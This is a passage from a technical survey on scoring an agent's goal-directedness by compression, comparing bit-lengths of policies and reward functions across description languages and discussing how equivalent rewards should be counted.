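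Finding optimal trees is NP-hard, so the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave each search 20 minutes, and most ran out of time. The size of a tree from an unfinished search is an upper bound on the length of the shortest policy, even if only trees are considered.

Another way to trace the curve is to subtract a penalty for length from the return and vary the penalty. *BASIL* (2025) evolves rule-based policies this way, with a penalty for each condition in the rules. This method can miss points on the curve. If a medium-sized policy is only slightly better than a small one and much worse than a large one, it won't have the highest score at any penalty.

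### Shrinking a trained network

Trained agents are usually neural networks, and an observer can look for a shorter policy that does as well by distillation, which trains a simpler policy to copy a more complex one. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled trained networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. They rewrote these policies as plain Python with every operation written out, then measured their size in bytes. Without this rewriting, policies of the same type had almost the same measured size regardless of how many parameters they had, because library calls hid the parameters.

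No type of policy was best in every task. A small network gave the best trade-off between size and return in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and a tree did so in the video game Pong. An observer can take the shortest policy across all these languages and add a bit or two to identify its language. But none of the small policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state consists of 180 numbers. They did worse than the agent, so for that game the experiment gives no upper bound on the length of the shortest policy that does as well.

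In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves and cut branches while checking the return. In most tasks, the return holds up at first and then drops sharply. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. If each split's threshold takes 8 bits, this shortens the policy from about 93 bits to 67.

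Their results for a version of LunarLander show how noisy such a curve can be. The tree with 1,024 leaves earned 236 points, the one with 116 earned 138, and the one with 32 earned 206, with standard deviations between about 90 and 165 points. The best policy with at most 116 leaves can't be worse than the best with at most 32, so the dip must come from the search or from chance. Distillation also fell short of the original network in harder tasks. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned 5,023 points and the network 8,898.

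Quantisation keeps the network but stores each weight in fewer bits. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained low-precision networks from scratch on five simulated robots. They first looked for the lowest precision that matched ordinary 32-bit networks, then for the narrowest hidden layers. This is close to the search the definition requires, because the small networks only have to achieve the same return, not copy another policy. The table converts their results into bits, assuming the usual design with two hidden layers and leaving out biases and scaling factors.

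| Robot | Width of hidden layers | Bits per weight | Bits for all weights | Same, for the 32-bit network of width 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | about 1,000 | 2.2 million |
| Ant | 64 | 2 | about 13,000 | 2.4 million |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | about 20,000 | 5.3 million |
| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | about 39,000 | 2.3 million |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | about 214,000 | 2.3 million |

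The size of the original network is evidently a poor guide to how long a policy has to be. A policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, needs at most about a two-thousandth of the bits in its standard network.

These bounds on the shortest competitor are loose for two reasons. Kresse and Lampert fixed the precision before they reduced the width, so a narrower network with more precise weights might have been shorter overall. They also accepted small networks whose average return was within one standard deviation of the large networks' average, which is more lenient than requiring them to do at least as well. For Hopper, the large networks averaged about 2,700 with a standard deviation of 700, so an average of 2,000 would have passed.

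Pruning removes weights altogether. *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) reports that removing 98% of the weights and storing the rest in 8 bits shrinks most networks for simulated robots 200-fold without loss of return. That figure leaves out the bits needed to record which weights remain. If the remaining weights are scattered at random, storing each one's position takes about 7 more bits, and the reduction falls to about 106-fold.

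### Charging a learner for its mistakes

A fourth method, prequential coding, does not encode the weights. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network, training program and list of states. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the policy's action in the first state, so a likely action takes fewer bits than an unlikely one. Both sides then train on that action, and the sender uses the updated network to encode the next one. By the end, the receiver has every action and can reproduce the final network.

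Suppose a network learns the table for cell 37 this way, and the code length per action falls steadily from 2 bits to 0 over the first 40 cells. The whole table then takes 40 bits instead of 200. The device model of Orseau and colleagues is also a prequential code, but it uses counts instead of a network.

Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied the method to MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. They encoded the labels in 4.1 kilobits, about 2% of their raw size, with a network that classified 99.5% of new images correctly. This total covers both the labels and the network that predicts them. To isolate the network's share, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) subtracts the number of bits the final network would still need to encode the data. On a plot of bits per example during training, the network's share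 is the area between the curve and its final level.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this idea. If the trained network fits its training data almost perfectly, the difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under the distribution of weights that training produces. For a single policy, the total is safer to use. The training program and the encoded actions together form a program that outputs the final network, so their combined length is a true upper bound if the observer also counts whatever generates the states.

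Exact prequential coding requires retraining the network after every example, so researchers usually retrain it after blocks of examples. The experiments in Blier and Ollivier and in Yang and colleagues used image labels, so their code lengths are weak evidence about how far policies can be compressed. Applying the method to an agent's own actions also means encoding every quirk in them. Encoding the actions of a simpler policy with the same return would give a tighter bound on the length of the shortest policy that does as well.

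### "Always take action A"

All these methods search for short policies, and one proposal treats shortness as a sign of a goal. *Goals and short descriptions* (Campolo, 2020) contrasts lookup tables with a policy trained to leave a maze. Describing that policy takes only the training algorithm and a procedure that finds the exit on the map and puts a reward there. As on the grid, this description does not get longer as the maze gets larger.

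A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that a short description is one aspect of goal-directedness but said it isn't sufficient. A policy that always takes action A is extremely short, and the reviewer would not call it goal-directed. Campolo replied that this agent isn't goal-directed mainly because it does nothing to ensure it can still take action A if something goes wrong. One could still say that its goal is to take action A and that it pursues this goal badly. Another commenter suggested that the difference is locality, since such a goal concerns only the agent's own output. Campolo found this distinction useful but did not accept that every goal must be about the world outside the agent.

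The answer is simpler under Kosoy's measure, where this agent has a g of about zero, like the grid agent that always moves left. Campolo's appendix notes that Kosoy uses complexity differently. Campolo requires the description that uses the goal to be short, and Kosoy also requires every equally good policy to be long.

The length of such policies depends on whether computing time counts. A commenter on *Goals and short descriptions* imagined a chess program like AlphaZero with a billion-byte network, trained by 50,000 bytes of code that used a 100-byte test for checkmate. If computing time doesn't count, the policy can be described in about 50,000 bytes, because running the training code reproduces the network. For a large network, the training code is likely to give a tighter bound than any amount of quantisation, but quantisation is probably better for a small controller. The weights of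 the quantised Hopper network take about 120 bytes, and a training program that includes a physics simulator would be much longer.

### Bits per decision

Psychologists and some reinforcement learning researchers use "policy complexity" for a different quantity, the mutual information between states and actions. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

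I(A; S) = E[ log π(a | s) − log p(a) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of an action in a given state, p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall, and E averages over the states and actions that occur. The result measures how much the agent's choice of action depends on the state, and it is zero for an agent that always takes the same action.

On the grid, the rule "step toward the target column, then the target row" moves right in 70 cells, left in 20, up in 6 and down in 3. If the agent visits all 99 cells equally often, the mutual information is about 1.2 bits per decision. Shuffling the same actions among the cells at random leaves the mutual information unchanged, but a typical shuffled policy takes more than 100 bits to write down, compared with 28 for the rule. Mutual information doesn't depend on how the actions are arranged, so it can't stand in for program length in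 g.

Mutual information does reflect a real burden on people, since experiments going back to William Hick found that reaction time rises roughly in line with the information a choice requires. Wu and Sims trained agents on two gridworlds with a penalty on mutual information. In both, policies that used more bits per decision earned higher returns. Their model predicts slow decisions next to holes and cliffs and fast ones elsewhere, though they set its timing constants arbitrarily and did not fit them to human data.

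Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, penalised a third kind of complexity, that of the action sequence. One of their agents lost reward when LZ4, a standard file-compression algorithm, needed more space to store its latest actions. Another lost reward when a neural network couldn't predict its next action from its previous ones. They compared both with standard agents on eight simulated control tasks, training each for a million steps.

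The LZ4 agent learned faster than the standard agents in most tasks, often ended with a higher return, and at worst matched the usual algorithm, soft actor-critic. It also earned the highest return at every level of observation noise. The agent with the learned predictor found simpler behaviour, such as holding one joint still, and earned the most reward per bit of action information in five of the eight tasks. This simplicity came with a lower return, about 75% of the LZ4 agent's in the hopping, running and walking tasks. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) uses a related approach, training the agent to make its actions easy to encode for someone who also sees a summary of the states.

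These results suggest that ordinary training often produces more complicated behaviour than is needed to achieve the same return. If so, compressing a standard agent will overestimate the length of the shortest policy that does as well, and an observer should also train agents with a penalty on policy length. But a compressible sequence of actions doesn't guarantee a short policy. A robot may walk with a regular rhythm on flat ground and still have a long program for recovering from a stumble, which won't show up in its recorded actions until it trips.

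## How many bits does a reward function cost?

We compare the length of the reward with the length of the shortest competing policy. The earlier examples encoded "arrive at cell 37" in 7 bits by assuming a language in which a reward can only name one target cell. Researchers who learn rewards from behaviour use richer languages. In the seven compared below, the same goal takes between 13 and 32,800 bits.

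### Cell 37 in seven languages

Suppose that rewards can only be +1, 0 or −1. A full table of rewards for 100 cells takes about 1.6 bits per cell, or 158 bits in total. A sparse list records only the nonzero rewards. It needs 6.7 bits for the number of nonzero cells, plus 7.6 bits per nonzero cell for its index and sign. A reward function with one nonzero cell therefore takes about 14 bits as a sparse list.

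An observer can also supply a list of features and write the reward as a weighted sum of them. If the list has ten features, one of which is "the agent is at cell 37", the ten weights take 16 bits.

A reward machine is a finite automaton. It moves between a few nodes as the agent triggers events, and it pays out on some of those moves. For cell 37 it needs two nodes, "waiting" and "done", and one event that leads from one to the other. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, give a formula for the length of an automaton. With logarithms to base 2 it is

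bits = 3 + 2 log m + 2 log k + (f + 1) log m + z (log k + 2 log m)

Here m is the number of nodes, k the number of event labels, f the number of nodes that count as success, and z the number of moves that change the node. The cell-37 machine has m = 2, k = 2, f = 1 and z = 1, so describing it takes 12 bits. Stating which cell triggers the event takes another 6.6 bits.

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about whole histories. Its operators include F ("at some point") and G ("at every point"). *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote et al., 2025) measures a formula's size by counting its operators and elementary statements, with a negated statement counted as one, so "F target" has size 2. The notation has six operators. One elementary statement and its negation bring the total to eight symbols, so each symbol takes 3 bits. "F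 target" therefore takes 6 bits, and the target's location takes 6.6 bits.

In Python, `lambda s:s==37` has 14 characters, or 112 bits. The last language is a small neural network that takes the row and column as inputs and has 256 hidden units, the width MacDermott and colleagues used in CliffWorld. Its 1,025 weights, including biases, take 32,800 bits at 32 bits each.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the number of parameters times the bits per parameter as a description length in the same way. A network's raw size is a valid code length but a very loose upper bound, because many settings of the weights produce the same reward. At 2 bits per weight, which was precise enough for some robot controllers, the network would still take 2,050 bits, ten times as many as the agent's whole lookup table takes.

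### A goal that needs memory

Now suppose the agent must collect a key, then open a door, and never touch lava. The key and the door occupy one cell each, and the lava covers ten.

A reward that depends only on the agent's cell cannot express this goal, however long its description. In the same cell, the agent should head for the key if it doesn't have it and for the door if it does, but a reward on cells has the same best moves there whatever happened before. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a more general limit that Abel and colleagues proved in 2021. For any finite environment, some division of the policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be reproduced by any reward on the current state. Abel and Ho compare a reward to the form of a sentence and the preferences over behaviour it expresses to the sentence's meaning, so in their terms a given language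 has no sentence for some meanings.

The usual fix is to include whether the agent has the key in the state, which doubles the number of states from 100 to 200 and the length of the full table. The sparse list needs 21 entries, one for the door when the agent has the key and two for each lava cell. The network gets a third input and grows to 1,281 weights.

The reward machine already has memory. It needs four nodes, for "no key", "has key", "done" and "failed", and four moves between them, so it takes 39 bits in Lauffer and colleagues' formula. In temporal logic the goal is F(key ∧ F(door)) ∧ G(¬lava), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This formula has eight symbols from a set of twelve, so it takes 29 bits. A Python function that reads the history as a string of tile letters can compute the reward in 45 characters.

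These three descriptions refer to "key", "door" and "lava" without saying where they are. If the map doesn't mark these tiles, the description must include their positions. It takes about 20 bits to locate the key and the door and to state the number of lava cells, and another 44 to pick ten lava cells out of the remaining 98.

| Language | Reach cell 37 | Key, door and lava, tiles marked on the map | Key, door and lava, tiles located in the description |
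| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal-logic formula | 13 | 29 | 92 |
| Sparse list | 14 | 189 | 189 |
| Weights on ten given features | 16 | 16 | 16, plus the features |
| Reward machine | 19 | 39 | 103 |
| Python | 112 | 360 | 424 |
| Full table | 158 | 317 | 317 |
| Neural network | 32,800 | 40,992 | 40,992 |

The ranking of the encodings by length depends on the goal. For cell 37, the sparse list is shorter than the reward machine, and Python is shorter than the full table. For the key and door, the sparse list is almost twice as long as the reward machine, even when the machine's length includes the bits needed to locate the tiles, and Python is longer than the full table.

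### What the features leave out

Weights on features take 16 bits for either goal because that number depends only on the length of the feature list. Whoever wrote the list included "the agent is at cell 37", and that feature contains the 6.6 bits needed to specify the cell in the other languages. For the key and door, the list has to include "the agent opened the door with the key", which is nearly the whole goal. If the features were only the row number and the column number, no weights would work, since a weighted sum of the two is always highest at an edge of the grid. With one feature per cell, the weights are the same as the full table.

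Supplying event labels leaves bits uncounted in the same way. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (2025), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay recover reward machines from behaviour, with an observer who knows which event each cell triggers. One of their tasks is to patrol four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. A table of the machine's transitions, with four nodes and four labels, takes 32 bits. The map that assigns one of four labels to each cell takes another 32, so the observer is given half of the description. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), they infer the labels as well.

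The bit count also depends on the labeling convention. Shehab and colleagues give each cell exactly one label. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) allows several events at once, so the machine needs a transition from each node for every combination of events. With three kinds of event, this doubles the transition table for the key and door from 32 bits to 64. With ten kinds, a four-node machine would need 8,192 bits, compared with 88 if each cell had one label.

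### When the constant matters

The guarantee that changing languages alters every length by at most a constant is of little help here, because it covers only languages that can run any program. Of the seven languages, only Python can. A sparse list, for example, cannot contain an interpreter for another language.

The guarantee holds for two general-purpose languages, but it can be too weak to be useful. On the ten-by-ten grid, a goal that needs no memory can save at most the 200 bits of the lookup table, and the key-and-door goal can save at most 400. Even a compact Python program for evaluating temporal-logic formulas would probably take a few hundred characters, or a couple of thousand bits. If two languages differ by a constant of that size, one could give the agent a high score and the other a strongly negative one without violating the theorem.

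A larger environment reduces the problem. The lookup table is as long as the uncompressed network at about 16,400 cells, a grid of roughly 128 by 128. At a million cells the table takes 2 million bits, so even a reward written as a network saves nearly all of them. A full reward table takes 1.6 million bits at that size, far more than the network.

However, a larger grid does not help an observer who is comparing candidate goals. In Python, "s==7" is one character shorter than "s==37", so a simplicity prior based on Python gives cell 7 a weight 256 times greater. This difference comes from the decimal numbering of the cells, not from anything about the agent. An observer who has watched an agent climb from cell 97 to cell 57 can't yet tell whether it is heading for cell 37 or cell 7, and will strongly favor cell 7. The bias goes away only if the agent acts in a way that fits one goal better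 than the other.

### Penalties in reward learning

Reward-learning methods have penalised complicated rewards since Ng and Russell (2000). Their method chooses the reward that maximises the margin by which the agent's actions beat the next-best ones, minus a multiple of the reward's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) instead fixes the margin and chooses the reward with the smallest L1 norm, which favours rewards that are zero in most states.

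The L1 norm is only a rough substitute for bits. A reward of 1 in one cell has the same norm as a reward of ½ in each of two cells, though the second needs a list about 50% longer. Komanduru and Honorio prove that with enough data their reward makes the observed policy optimal, but they don't claim that it is the agent's own reward.

Automata have a length in the ordinary sense. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) minimises a two-part code, which adds the size of the automaton to the surprise of the demonstrations, their negative log probability under a maximum-entropy agent like the one in MEG. The search proposes an automaton, finds a path that would make the demonstrations less surprising if it were reclassified as a success or failure, and looks for a small automaton that agrees with the new classification.

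The search was tested on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and a recharging station, where an agent that gets wet has to dry off before it recharges. From one or two demonstrations, the search found automata that contained the drying rule, but they differed from the true automaton on what counts as success after the agent has visited a certain kind of tile. Nothing the agent could do in that grid within the 15-step planning horizon would have revealed which was right, and many of the rival automata had exactly the same score.

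Roy and colleagues search formulas in order of size and stop at the shortest that is true of every good policy in a sample and false of every bad one. In their example, which resembles the key and door, an agent has to fetch coffee, take it to an office and avoid a decoration. The formula they find depends heavily on which bad policies are in the sample. If none of them ever reached the office, the two-symbol formula "F office" would separate the good policies from the bad, and the search would stop without including the coffee.

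Program search is the most flexible approach. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intent as a Python program by working backwards from a planner. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python and improve them over many rounds, keeping those that best separate the states in expert demonstrations from other states. It selects programs by fit alone, with no length penalty, and relies on code itself as an implicit restraint.

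An observer could use a language model as the prior, so that a program's length would be the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it. Familiar goals would then have very short programs. But the model's weights would become part of the description language, and they contain far more information about keys, doors and lava than any list of features.

### Whether the shortest reward was the true one

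Shehab and colleagues' work on reward machines gives the clearest evidence, because they know the true machine and their method finds the smallest one that fits. The observer in their 2025 paper knows the map, the labels and the probability of each action in each cell after each history of events. If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint. A SAT solver, which checks whether a set of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once, then looks for a machine with one node, then two, and so on until one meets every constraint. A separate inverse reinforcement learning step finds the rewards.

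Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers a machine that induces the same behaviour as the true one if the observer has seen long enough histories. A sufficient length is the number of cells times the square of the maximum number of nodes, which is 256 events for the patrol task. In practice, histories of six events were enough, and the solver found six machines, all of them the true one with its nodes renamed. The researchers also recovered the true machine when they added a hallway between the rooms, which required histories of nine events, and when the task was to stack three blocks in a given sequence of arrangements.

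In another block-stacking task, the shortest machine was not the true one. The agent had to reach arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through a forbidden arrangement, d. The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for having passed through d. In both, the agent has nothing left to gain and acts at random, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which of the two it is in. More than 1,000 machines fit the behaviour when four nodes are allowed, and a smaller one fits when only three are allowed.

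With four labels, a transition table takes 32 bits for four nodes and 19 for three, so an observer with a simplicity prior would prefer the three-node machine to the true four-node one by about 8,000 to 1. Further observation would not change these odds, because the two machines predict the same actions. This error does little harm when measuring goal-directedness, since the smaller machine explains the behaviour just as well in fewer bits, but it matters for finding out whether the agent distinguishes success from failure.

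When Shehab and colleagues inferred the labels too, nine-step histories again left only renamed copies of the true labelled machine, 12 for a pick-up-and-deliver task and 36 for the patrol. With three-step histories, over 150,000 labelled machines fitted the delivery task. A code that gives the patrol task 36 names uses 5.2 more bits than necessary to describe it, but an observer can recover those bits by adding up the probabilities of all 36.

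These experiments assume that the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities and that the agent is optimal apart from a preference for randomness. When the data contain errors, the shortest perfect fit can be wrong. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded history with a group of similar ones and look for the shortest formula that fits at least one history in each group. The formulas they find are closer to the true ones than those from earlier methods. According to *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), work from 2019 showed that the smallest reward machine is not necessarily the best one when the agent can't see the whole state.

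GRACE provides less direct evidence because Sapora and colleagues did not measure the length of its reward programs. In BabyAI, a set of simulated mazes, eight demonstrations per task were enough to produce programs that ranked every expert state above every other state, including in held-out data. On most tasks, agents trained with these programs did about as well as agents trained with the true reward. But on a new task that required opening a matching door, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained with the true reward. The program may have captured the wrong goal, or the right one in a form that was hard to learn from. Either way, ranking the states perfectly did not guarantee a reward that could replace the true one.

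### Recomputing the score

Changing the language used to write tasks can change the inferred goal even when the demonstrations stay the same. Lauffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with lava and drying tiles, but wrote each task as several small automata that must all be satisfied, instead of one large automaton. This recovered the task exactly, whereas the single automaton from the earlier work allowed a sequence of visits that the task forbids. The new language did better because it gives separate rules short descriptions. In another of their examples, two ordering rules need nine nodes when combined into a single automaton.

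A careful study should therefore compute its scores in several languages, including at least one that can express memory, and report which conclusions hold in all of them. It should also count the bits in any labels or features the observer supplied. The next table does this for the two goals on the grid, subtracting the length of each reward from the length of the agent's policy and assuming a shared rule for ties. The policy for the key and door is a lookup table over 200 states, which takes 400 bits, and the description has to locate the tiles.

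| Language for the reward | Cell 37, against the 200-bit lookup table | Cell 37, against the 28-bit decision tree | Key and door, against the 400-bit lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal-logic formula | 187 | 15 | 308 |
| Sparse list | 186 | 14 | 211 |
| Ten given features, not counted | 184 | 12 | 384 |
| Reward machine | 181 | 9 | 297 |
| Python | 88 | −84 | −24 |
| Full table | 42 | −130 | 83 |
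| Neural network | about −32,600 | about −32,800 | about −40,600 |

A goal shortens the lookup table for cell 37 in every language except the network, whose length is a loose upper bound. The key-and-door agent has the larger compression gain in five languages and the smaller one in Python. The saving over the decision tree is the least secure of these results, since it is at most 15 bits and disappears in three of the languages.

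Part of that last disagreement comes from mixing languages. The −84 figure compares a goal written in Python with a policy written in the compact notation for trees. The same rule, "step toward column 7, then row 3", takes 45 characters of Python, or 360 bits, so the goal saves 248 bits when both are written in Python. A study should write the policy and the reward in the same language wherever it can. Even then, the saving ranges from a few bits to a few hundred, so for a grid of this size a study can report that the saving is positive but should not attach much meaning to its magnitude.

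## How should rewards that lead to the same behaviour be counted?

Most of the bit counts for cell 37 so far are for one reward, which gives 1 for arriving at the cell and 0 otherwise. Many other rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, and some take thousands of bits to write down. A reward equivalence class is a set of rewards that an observer cannot tell apart by the behaviour they induce. If the description length depends on which member of the class the observer writes down, so does the compression gain.

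### Scaling, constants and potentials

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent collects rewards forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, this adds 10c to the return of every policy.

On the running grid, though, the episode ends at cell 37, so adding a constant c to the reward can change the goal. An agent that never reaches that cell collects c at every step, for a total of 10c. When c is greater than 1/9, this is more than it would get by going to cell 37 from anywhere on the grid, so the best policy is to avoid the cell.

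Potential shaping is a much larger family of changes. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the extra terms over the first three steps of an episode, with their discounts:

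[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In a long episode, the discount shrinks the last state's term towards zero, and if the episode ends, the final state's potential must be zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state. No policy can change that state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, adds that the value of every policy shifts in this way, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

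Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Klassen gives the example of a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. With a potential-based reward, riding away would have cancelled whatever the bicycle had gained by riding towards the goal.

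### Rewriting the goal of reaching cell 37

In one language, the reward for arriving at each cell is +1, 0 or −1. Apart from scaling, the only shaping possible in this language on the grid gives every cell except cell 37 the same potential. Four reward functions therefore rank all policies identically. The last column compares the sparse list with the 200-bit lookup table.

| Reward at cell 37 | Reward at every other cell | Full table (bits) | Sparse list (bits) | Compression gain with the sparse list |
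| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0 | 158 | 14 | 186 |
| 0 | −1 | 158 | 763 | −563 |
| +1 | −1 | 158 | 771 | −571 |
| −1 | −1 | 158 | 771 | −571 |

Designers of gridworlds use both the first and the second version all the time, and nobody considers "−1 per step until you arrive" a more complicated goal. The reward in the last row is −1 everywhere, so it doesn't single out cell 37, and the agent heads there only because the episode ends there. A language with an instruction for "every cell" could encode this reward in a few bits. An observer should therefore count the rule for ending the episode as part of the goal, because otherwise the bits needed to specify the target are left out.

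Random potentials make the goal's description far longer. Suppose each cell except 37 gets a random whole-number potential from 0 to 15. If cell 97 has potential 5 and cell 87 has potential 3, the reward for moving from 97 to 87 changes from 0 to 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3. The grid has 396 possible transitions before the episode ends. The plain reward is nonzero on four of them, and the shaped reward on about 390. A sparse list uses 8.6 bits to identify each nonzero transition and 8 bits for its value, so the goal's description grows from 75 bits to about 6,500.

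Shaping changes the length of the reward's description but not how well the reward predicts the agent. It shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount, so it changes neither the set of best actions, which an epsilon-greedy model uses, nor the differences between action values, which a Boltzmann model uses. MEG, which is unaffected by scale, is unaffected by shaping too, because shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant.

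The question of how to count equivalent rewards arises because researchers write goals as rewards for single steps. Kosoy's utility functions assign a number to an entire history, and shaping changes that number only by an amount that depends on the first state. Since g counts only the best case, a longer description of the same goal can't lower g.

If the potential of each state is its optimal value, the shaped reward is 0 for every best action and negative for all others. This looks like the tailor-made reward that lists what the agent does, but it is equivalent to "arrive at cell 37". An observer who finds such a reward table therefore has to look for a shorter equivalent before concluding that the agent has no simple goal.

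### What the observer can see

Like shaping, moving reward between the states where an action might land leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the average reward for the action stays the same. Suppose a move succeeds 70% of the time and slips 30% of the time. A reward of +3 for success and −7 for a slip averages to zero, which is equivalent to no reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It also allows any reward for transitions that never happen.

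They worked out exactly which changes are invisible for different kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of it.

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
| --- | --- |
| Every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| A Boltzmann policy with known β | Shaping and redistribution |
| Episodes from that Boltzmann policy | The same, and any change to transitions the agent can't reach |
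| Episodes from an agent that takes only best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states it visits |

How many rewards lead to the same behaviour depends heavily on the model of the agent. For example, suppose the reward for cell 37 is changed to include a penalty of 1 for bumping into the outer wall. The best policy never bumps into the wall, so the best actions stay the same and an epsilon-greedy model makes the same predictions. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 20, however, the probability that an agent in cell 97 moves up rises from 0.66 to 0.83, because the agent no longer wastes moves on the wall. If the agent really has the penalty, an observer who uses the Boltzmann model has to encode it, while an observer who uses the epsilon-greedy model can leave it out.

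Even more rewards fit the behaviour if we observe the agent in only some states. Suppose it always starts in cell 97 and walks straight up to cell 37. It might also value cell 0, but from every cell on this route, cell 0 is ten steps further away than cell 37, so a reward there of up to about 2.8 would never change the agent's path.

### Looking for the shortest member

The most direct remedy is to count only the description length of the shortest reward in the class. Jenner and Gleave (2022) do something close to this in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, although their aim was to make rewards easier for people to read. They use gradient descent to search over potentials for the shaped version of a reward with the lowest penalty, and one of the penalties they use is an L1 penalty like Ng and Russell's.

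One of their tests uses a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 in a single corner cell. They disguised this reward with potentials based on the distance to the goal and with random potentials. In each case the search returned a reward close to the original.

The method did less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pairs of episodes. These remained noisy after the search, which suggests that the learning algorithms had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward. This is sensible for a compression score, since a reward full of real errors should take more bits to describe. But the search might also stop early, and the L1 penalty only approximates bits. The length found is an upper bound on the shortest description, so the score may be too low.

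Enlarging the class of rewards counted as equivalent can only shorten its shortest member or leave it unchanged. The class has to match the model of the agent's mistakes, or rewards counted as equivalent will predict different actions. Jenner and Gleave point out that even counting rewards as equivalent when they differ only by shaping can be too permissive, because shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from. A real training algorithm may then produce different agents from two rewards that share the same optimal policies.

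### Adding up the class

Another remedy is to add the prior weights of all the rewards in a class and convert the total back into bits. Suppose again that the potentials lie between 0 and 15, and that each reward is written as a target followed by 99 potentials of 4 bits each. This takes 6.6 + 396 bits, or about 403. Every target has 2^396 shaped versions, each with a weight of about 2^(−403). Their weights sum to 2^(−6.6), so the class takes 6.6 bits, the same as the target alone.

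The marginal likelihood automatically adds together the prior probabilities of equivalent rewards, since these rewards give the same probability to the same actions. An observer who can compute it over the whole language doesn't need to know which rewards are equivalent.

How many bits the addition saves depends on the language. In the full table of +1, 0 and −1, the class for cell 37 has only the four members listed above, so the total falls only from 158 bits to about 156. It stays that high because the table allows 3^100 rewards, nearly all of which describe other goals. The sum also favours goals that a language can write in unusually many ways, and the number of ways may be unrelated to how simple the goals are. With real-valued potentials there is no finite list to add up, so the observer has to choose a distribution over potentials.

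### Canonical forms

A canonical form is a rule that turns every member of a class into the same representative. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one as part of a distance called EPIC:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. The average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the potential of s. The term for s′ cancels its potential in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then measures the correlation between two canonical rewards, so the result does not depend on their scale either.

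This makes description lengths consistent but not short. For example, the plain reward for arriving at cell 37 averages 0.01 from any cell if all 100 cells are equally likely destinations. The formula's corrections then add up to 0.009 − 0.01 − 0.009 = −0.01, so the canonical form is 0.99 for arriving at cell 37 and −0.01 for every other transition. A sparse list of the nonzero rewards would need an entry for every transition.

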